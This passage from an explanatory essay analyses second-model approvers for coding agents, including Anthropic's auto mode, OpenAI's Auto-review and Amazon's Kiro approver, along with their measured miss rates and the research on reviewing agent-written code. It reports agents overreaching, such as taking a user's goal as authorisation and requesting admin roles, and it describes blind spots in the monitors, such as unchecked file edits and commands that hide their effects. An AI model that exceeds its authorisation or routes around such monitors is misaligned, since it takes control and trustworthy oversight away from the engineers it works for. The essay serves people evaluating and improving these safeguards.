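4. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, to a fast filter. This is a model, called the classifier, that outputs a single yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
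5. If the filter flags the call, the classifier looks at the same material again, but this time it reasons before deciding.
6. If the classifier still objects, the agent gets a denial in place of the tool's result. The denial gives the reason and tells the agent to find a safer path instead of working around the block.

After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the process.

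During the login repair, the agent could therefore read and edit the session code freely. The command that runs the tests would go to the fast filter and probably pass. A command to reset the shared database should fail there, and the reasoning stage would then decide whether the engineer's five words had authorised it.

The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or bypassing review. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add their own servers, rules and exceptions. Anthropic later added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier should block these even if the user asks for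 them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or type the command herself.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages, because an agent that wants to delete a branch might write that the user had "implicitly approved" it, and the classifier might believe this. It also removes what the tools return, since files and web pages are where an attacker would plant instructions. (A separate check scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious.)

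Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier often lacks the facts it needs. If the agent queries a computing cluster and then cancels job abc123, the classifier isn't given the list that shows whose job it was. An engineer reading a one-line prompt has much the same problem, though she may remember the name of her own job. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. For example, the classifier is now given the engineer's uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination of a push is public or private.

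### Auto-review and "Approve for me"

OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, checks far fewer actions. Codex works inside its sandbox without review, and the approver reviews an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox's boundary, for instance to reach a blocked website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

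The reviewer is another Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives the main agent's visible messages and the tool outputs. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to planted text. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and may still refuse it.

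Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the remaining 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of these. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

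They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests users would allow, but if the users had approved them without reading, it is weak evidence that the approvals were right. The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

In Amazon's "Approve for me", which Giri and Raina announced for Kiro in November 2026, the second model can allow an action, block it, or refer it to the user when uncertain. The other two lack this third option. The feature is off by default and reviews only actions that the user's rules don't cover.

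| | Auto mode | Auto-review | "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Shell commands and most other calls, except reading and in-project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions that no rule covers |
| What it can decide | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| When it gives up | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | 3 steps in a row with a blocked action |

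In a week of use by Amazon's staff, about 30% of actions went to Kiro's reviewing model. It passed about 2% of those on to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions overall. Kiro had previously asked before 158 in every 1,000 tool calls, although that figure comes from a different sample. Asking only when unsure is close to the rule for weighing questions against mistakes, provided the model can reliably detect its own uncertainty. Giri and Raina give no error rates, so their results don't show whether it can.

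### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026. It measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and false negatives on the 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

| | Acceptable calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
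| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The model misses more overreaching actions when it reasons. This is because the second stage sees only calls that the fast filter has flagged, so it can release some of them but can't catch any that the filter missed. Most of the calls it releases are harmless, but of the 52 overreaching actions, it released five or six that the fast filter would have stopped.

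Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this. Control returns to the user after twenty denials. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would be denied twenty times in about 235 checked calls. At 0.4%, that would take 5,000 calls.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of its misses, the classifier treats consent to a goal, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a specific action. Sometimes it infers consent from an earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic says it tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. This is a serious weakness, because to prevent overreach an approver mainly needs to distinguish a goal from an authorised action.

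Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces many more false alarms than real catches when dangerous calls are rare. If 1 call in 5,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, auto mode would stop one or two dangerous calls and about 40 harmless ones in every 10,000 it checks. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the agent was about to do damage. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone would produce that share if each session had about 26 checked calls.

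### The evidence behind the August default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended the default to every plan. Anthropic justified the change with several tests.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%. If each tester had reviewed whatever auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have been only half a percentage point higher than auto mode's alone, so adding a tired human reviewer achieves almost nothing, at least for commands like these.

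But the planted commands probably favored the classifier. They were clearly dangerous and came from outside the session, so the user was unlikely to have said anything that sounded like consent. Real overreach grows out of the user's own request. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen, the 89% would only measure how the classifier handles those dozen, however many testers saw them.

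Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

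This doesn't establish that auto mode caused less harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both modes. The pipeline might well flag more auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer or because a blocked attempt makes a flag more likely. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the criteria for flagging them. Users also chose their own mode, which could by itself produce a difference in the rates.

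The grades may also be unreliable, because the model had to decide how explicitly a user had asked for an action, which is the judgement that auto mode most often gets wrong. If the grader made the same mistake, it would count an overwritten code history as requested and leave that harm out of auto mode's total. Anthropic reports no comparison of the grades with human judgements. The company was also evaluating its own product while launching it as the default.

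Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives better evidence of whether the classifier improved. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement seems real because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the hidden attacks, but Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes the project as the company's first external campaign of this kind and advertises a monitoring tool for coding agents, so Apollo has a commercial interest in this market.

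Testers have got harmful actions past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's approvers, and neither company presents its approver as a guarantee.

### AmPermBench, a test with ambiguous requests

The first independent evaluation gave a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might cover and how much was at stake. One was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where other people's jobs had very similar names. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what the user had authorised.

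The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Unauthorised actions | Of those, let through | Authorised actions | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that nothing checked | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The agent often couldn't find the proper command for a task, so it opened the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects and edited the entries directly. Auto mode let these edits through unchecked because the file was in the project folder. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

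This part of the result depends on the test's design. The simulation treats deleting a line from a file as deleting the stored object, but on most real systems the object would still be there. The gap does matter for teams that control their servers through files in the repository, where an edited line can shut down a real service once the change takes effect.

The 70.3% is stronger evidence against the classifier, which examined those calls and allowed them. On the branch requests, where the agent used only ordinary version-control commands, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. Anthropic gives "Clean up old branches" as an example of what auto mode should stop. The classifier seemed better at detecting a command that deleted many things at once than one that deleted a single wrong thing, but there were few cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

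Auto mode made little difference for whole tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the 128 requests in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of four requests.

The study has its own weaknesses. The researchers used another model, Claude Opus, to identify unauthorised actions, and a human checker agreed with its classifications in 44 of 50 cases. They ran each request once, with one agent model, using the version of auto mode that predated Anthropic's work with Apollo.

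### How 17% and 81% can both be right

Both figures give the share of bad actions that auto mode let through, but they cover different bad actions. In each of Anthropic's 52 cases, somebody had refused or flagged the action, so it was conspicuous enough for a person to notice. Ji and colleagues placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They also counted edits that never reach the classifier, which account for the whole difference between 70% and 81%.

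A simple mixture shows how far the choice of cases can move the result. Assume that the classifier misses 11% of obvious dangers, as in the tester experiment, and 70% of ambiguous ones, as in AmPermBench. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 17%

If all the requests are ambiguous, the miss rate is 70%. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. An engineer's miss rate will depend on how she words her requests and on how many things in her systems have similar names. A precise request on a tidy project should have a much lower miss rate than "clean up the old ones" on a shared cluster.

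### Commands that hide their effects

A later evaluation, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a second model can also miss damage from commands that look harmless. For example, `make clean` usually deletes temporary build files, but what it actually deletes depends on a file in the project. In each of the 102 tasks built for the evaluation, a harmless-looking command also deletes or overwrites something important. The agent did the damage in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode and in 71.6% with no approver, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance. On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

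These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they can't be compared directly with the 17% and the 81%. They also provide little evidence about Anthropic's own classifier model, because the researchers replaced it with one of OpenAI's smaller models and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The runs without an approver also used different agent software. The study mainly tests the design of auto mode, in which the approver judges a command by its text.

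The researchers propose an alternative called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container with the network off, and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and approver model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-effect tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The first result overstates Caper's benefit because the researchers wrote those tasks to expose the weakness Caper addresses. SABER is a fairer test, and the improvement there is still substantial.

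It also fits the finding that people refuse more unsafe requests when the prompt states the consequence. Models and people both seem to judge a command better when they can see what it does. But the method works only for effects that stay inside the container. A snapshot can't restore a production database on another server, so actions that affect outside systems still need a decision before they run.

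### Does delegated approval restore control or give it away?

Engineers often approve prompts without reading them or turn the prompts off, and Anthropic argues that auto mode is an improvement on both because it stops most obvious dangers and doesn't tire as the session goes on. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch, which a person might have missed on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

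The earlier calculation, which assumed 200 decisions a day with 1 in 5,000 dangerous, gives a rough estimate of the benefit. An engineer as attentive as the testers would approve something harmful every 29 working days. Auto mode would do so every 147 days at a miss rate of 17%, but every 31 days at 81%, which is hardly better than the testers. The benefit also shrinks if the agent runs more commands. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If an engineer used this to run three times as many commands, auto mode would approve something harmful every 49 days, even at the 17% miss rate.

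Willison agrees that people tire of prompts, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the planted commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

OpenAI's Auto-review is a second barrier behind a sandbox that already contains most actions, and OpenAI requires that sandbox for its own staff. It advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default, so for many users the classifier is the main protection for the rest of their computer. The classifier misses one dangerous action in six, which makes it reasonable as a second barrier but poor as the only one.

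Approval by a second model gives an engineer who worked in bypass mode a check she didn't have, and she gives up nothing for it. But an engineer who carefully read each command loses the chance to stop a bad one, and if the model misses it, she may not find out until the damage is visible. Anthropic admitted in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

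Some engineers already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman of Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they don't show how common such caution is. Switching modes by hand also works only if the engineer remembers to do it before the agent issues a dangerous command.

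An ask rule is more dependable because Claude Code applies it before the call reaches the classifier. In the login project, the rule for `npm run db:reset` would still bring up a prompt in auto mode, even if the classifier would have approved the reset, and the engineer could ask her colleagues whether anyone was using the database.

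## Checking finished code that the engineer did not write

Auto mode leaves edits to project files for the engineer to review later, so an edit that makes every login session last a year goes into the diff. Whether anyone catches it depends on how well people review seemingly working code that they didn't write.

### Why it differs from reviewing a colleague's work

Engineers already found each other's code hard to review, and earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. But a colleague who submits a login fix has usually thought about it for a while. If the reviewer asks why she set the session length to 30 minutes, her answer is informative because she remembers choosing it.

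An agent's change has no such author. The engineer who typed "fix the failing login test" can say what she wanted, but she may never have thought about session length. The agent will give a reason if asked, but a model's account of its own behaviour may be plausible and untrue, as in the Replit case. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. They reported paying more attention to the size of the change and the prompter's expertise than to the usual cues about authorship. They also reported much the same range of checks as for human-written code, though nobody observed them reviewing.

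The code also has fewer visible signs of error. A person who has misunderstood a problem often writes clumsy code, which alerts the reviewer, whereas a model can write tidy code with sensible names around faulty logic. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code may pass only because both are based on the same misunderstanding.

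Many changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found higher review rates in public repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

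Missing reviews also make merge times hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, and suggests that the agents' pull requests may be narrower in scope. Some may also have merged quickly because nobody read them, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human ones.

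### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished code. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, such as totalling a gym member's charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

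Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one participant's last task, which produced no usable data. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A team therefore can't rely on its engineers' confidence to pick out the changes that need a second look.

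Resolved tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes and unresolved ones 5.8. The difference overstates the extra time spent on inspection, since anyone who finds a defect also has to repair it. But participants spent a larger share of the resolved tasks without typing, 62% compared with 43%, which may mean they were reading or thinking.

Few of the misses came from doing nothing, because in 65 of the 71 tasks participants did some checking beyond what the study required. The 43 misses break down like this:

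| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. One participant reported running the test cases and the checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

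An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive. If the effect is real, the remaining errors could be harder to catch as agents become more reliable, because each error would follow a longer run of good work.

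### One defect and the test that exposes it

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version treated a refund as a cancellation, so it ignored refunds too. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these totals:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
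| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The second passes because the faulty code handles cancellations correctly, even though it looks like a careful test of an unusual case. To choose the right test, a reviewer has to go back to the requirements and, for each rule, look for a required result that the code might get wrong.

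Nine of the 12 participants who had this defect resolved it. Only one in 12 resolved the defect in the task about class times, where the agent had written `<=` instead of `<`. As a result, the code merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with the one that began at ten in the same room. A test with two back-to-back classes would have revealed the error.

Catch rates for the six defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, so a team of experienced engineers might well do better. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

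Real defects should be harder to find than those in the tasks, which involved a single function each, because a real change can span many files and depend on code that the reviewer has never seen. The participants also had unusually good reasons for suspicion, since four of their six tasks came with faulty code and they saw their results after the first three. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. However, one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

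### A company that doubled its output

Engineers in the experiment had one function to check at a time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

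The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the effect. They also consider the company close to a best case, since it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new repositories.

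Review didn't keep pace. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The way the company reviewed code changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

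The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve without comment after a careful reading that finds no problems, but this pattern is what one would expect if they had less time for each change. In Wu and colleagues' survey of other developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code.

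### What flat revert rates show

The company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix rather than a new feature than they were after their other changes. These figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because at least one of them should have worsened if the extra code had regularly broken the product on release.

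The revert rate doesn't show that the code was as good as before. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Nobody would complain about a login session that lasts a year, and the company might discover it only after someone misused a stolen laptop. The rate also misses code that works but is hard to maintain.

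The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat or falls. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level raised pull requests per developer to 1.8 times their earlier number, reverts to 1.4 times, and bug-fix pull requests to 2.6 times. Reverts therefore fell as a share of pull requests even though there were more of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones made by AI.

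The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they start approving changes they would once have questioned, the rate stays flat or rises.

### How many changes a team can review

Consider a team of ten engineers who open pull requests at that company's rate. With 21 working days in a month, they would open about 10 a day before the increase and 21 a day after it. The rest of the example rests on assumptions:

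- A real review of a 35-line change takes 30 minutes. The reviewer reads the request, the diff and the surrounding code, and runs at least one case chosen to break it.
- Review time grows in proportion to size, so a 61-line change takes 52 minutes.
- Each engineer has one hour a day for reviewing, which gives the team ten hours.

The share of changes that can get a real review is the number of hours available divided by the number needed:

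| Situation | Changes a day | Minutes each | Hours needed | Share reviewed in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 30 | 5 | 100% |
| More changes, same size | 21 | 30 | 10.5 | 95% |
| More changes, larger size | 21 | 52 | 18.2 | 55% |
| More and larger changes, skimmed | 21 | 10 | 3.5 | 100%, but not a real review |

On these assumptions, the team could barely keep up with the extra changes if they stayed small, and if they were larger, nearly half would get no real review. The bottom row shows that the team could still report that a person approved everything, because ten minutes per change fits easily into the day and the records would look the same as after a real review.

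The 30 minutes could be too low if AI-generated code takes longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, although He and colleagues found no such increase at their company. The figure could also be too high, since a reviewer who knows the project well may need much less time for a routine change.

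Properly reviewing every change would take each engineer about 1.8 hours a day, nearly a quarter of an eight-hour day. A company could use the time its agents save for these reviews. But a target for merged pull requests, like the one at the company in the study, rewards engineers for opening more changes rather than for reviewing them.

### Tests in place of reading

Tests can run on every change with little effort, so many teams would like to read the tests and leave the code to the agent. That works only if people can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. Tests check code with assertions, which are lines that stop with an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect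 ones only 49%, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

One of the paper's examples shows why these errors are easy to miss. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion looks plausible because it checks that such a pair exists whenever the function answers yes, but a function that always answers no would also pass. The assertion also skips pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer for a list containing the same number twice.

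Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones and raised confidence compared with no explanation. The study used short functions and assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models would probably do better. It still measures how well people spot wrong assertions, though, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to see.

Correct tests can also miss defects because they run in a simplified environment. In Weber and colleagues' exam-grading project, the agent drafted both the code and the tests, and nobody reviewed the code line by line. Four features passed every test and then failed in use. The tests had replaced the browser and the language-model service with mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. One feature produced empty output because the real service cut its reply short at a length limit, which the mock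 never did. The most serious defect, which was unrelated to the mocks, made changes to one exam appear in another. It went undetected through several hundred passing tests until a person using the application noticed it.

An engineer gets more from tests if she chooses the cases herself before the agent writes the code. For the login fix, she might require that a session still works after 29 minutes and has expired after 31. The agent can write the test code, but it shouldn't be able to change those numbers. Code that keeps a session open for a year would then fail the test. The test would still miss any problem she hadn't thought of, such as a session that survives a password change.

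### Review by another model

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source repositories, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified the bug in 47.7% of cases.

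The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. The paper gives human reviewers a score of 50%, but only because the researchers selected equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The more useful result is that Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs people had missed. Combined with the half that people caught, this gives

50% + 0.5 × 64.2% ≈ 82%

so a second model adds a good deal to human review, but the two together still missed nearly one bug in five.

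The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. Finding the rest required knowing the wider project or running the program, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten steps. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the less visible bugs, but the models may also have seen some of the public code in training.

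The benchmark counts known bugs found but not false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change. At that rate, the ten-engineer team would get about 130 comments a day, and the study doesn't show how many would be worth reading. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

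Inaccurate code comments or change descriptions misled some AI reviewers. This matters more when an agent wrote the change, because it probably wrote the description too. If the description says that sessions now "expire correctly", a reviewing model may rely on that instead of working out the date. A model from the same family as the agent might also misinterpret the request in the same way. The benchmark doesn't test this, and since its changes date back to 2015, people must have written many of them.

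### Smaller changes

Smaller changes are easier to review. In Yang and colleagues' data, AI reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a larger diff, or in one that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and settings. Earlier research suggests the same is true of human reviewers. An engineer can ask the agent to submit the clock fix and the "remember me" fix separately, and to leave out any tidying she didn't request.

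But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read, and it can hide a defect that appears only when the parts are combined. One pull request might extend sessions for users who tick "remember me", while another ticks the box by default. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they keep everyone logged in on shared computers. A small change doesn't guarantee a good review either. The defect in the class times was one extra character in a short function, and 11 of 12 people failed to resolve it.

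### Review by risk

The team in the example has ten hours a day for reviews that take 52 minutes each, so it can properly review 11 of its 21 daily changes and has to choose which ones. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without a human review. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the effort to the complexity of the change. But complexity alone is a poor guide, because changing a single number can make a login session last a year. Possible harm should count for more, so the team should first review changes that affect logins, payments or permissions, or that delete data.

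The team can set its code server to require human review of changes to the files that handle these things. This rule doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work, but it can miss a risky change in a file that isn't on the list. For example, if the session code uses a shared date function, an edit to that function can change how long people stay logged in without touching any listed file.

To find such gaps, the team could fully review a random sample of the changes it would otherwise let through. Suppose it reviews 50 of them, which takes about 43 hours, and finds no serious defect. The true rate of serious defects could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of this size would be clean. With ten unread changes a day, that would be three serious defects a week. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 clean reviews. Sampling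 can therefore reveal that a category of changes is riskier than the team thought, but it is less useful for proving that the category is safe to leave unread.

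## Whether engineers keep the knowledge to take over

A team that merges an agent's changes without reading them may still have to repair them later. If customers can't log in and the agent can't find the cause, someone has to work out what the session code does. The team's ability to do that depends on what its members learn and remember while an agent does most of the programming.

### The ironies of automation

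Operators in industrial plants faced this problem long before software engineers did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators therefore get the hardest interventions and lose the everyday practice that would prepare them.

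Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring a plant may be inexperienced again when he takes over. Operators learn how a plant behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

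Asking the operator just to watch doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

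Human-factors researchers call the resulting handicap the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system and then making the system fail. Poor awareness of the situation accompanied slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that automation that carried out the task helped people during normal operation but hurt their recovery when it failed, a finding that fits coding agents closely.

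### What carries over to code

Some of Bainbridge's concerns barely apply to programming. A plant operator whose timing is out of practice can overcorrect and make the plant oscillate, but editing a session file doesn't depend on timing. Unlike an aircraft in flight, code also stays still while someone reads it. An engineer can reproduce the login failure twenty times on a copy of the project and, if she still doesn't understand it, come back to it the next day.

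But her knowledge of the code is as vulnerable as the operator's knowledge of the plant. She learns how sessions work by changing them and seeing what breaks, and an agent that does this for her takes away that practice. Experienced engineers who now supervise agents learned to program by hand, so a team may not notice the loss until it depends on engineers who didn't learn that way.

The comparison with a plant is closest when software fails while it is running. Customers may be locked out, or the program may be writing bad records to the database, while the engineer is still working out the cause. She needs to know what changed this week and what the agents were in the middle of doing. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. An agent could do the same by making the login page retry a failing service five times, which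 keeps the test passing while the service gets worse.

An agent can explain the code to an engineer, which a plant's controller couldn't do for its operator. This helps only when the agent is available, and the explanation may contain the same misunderstanding that caused the fault.

### Taking the agent away

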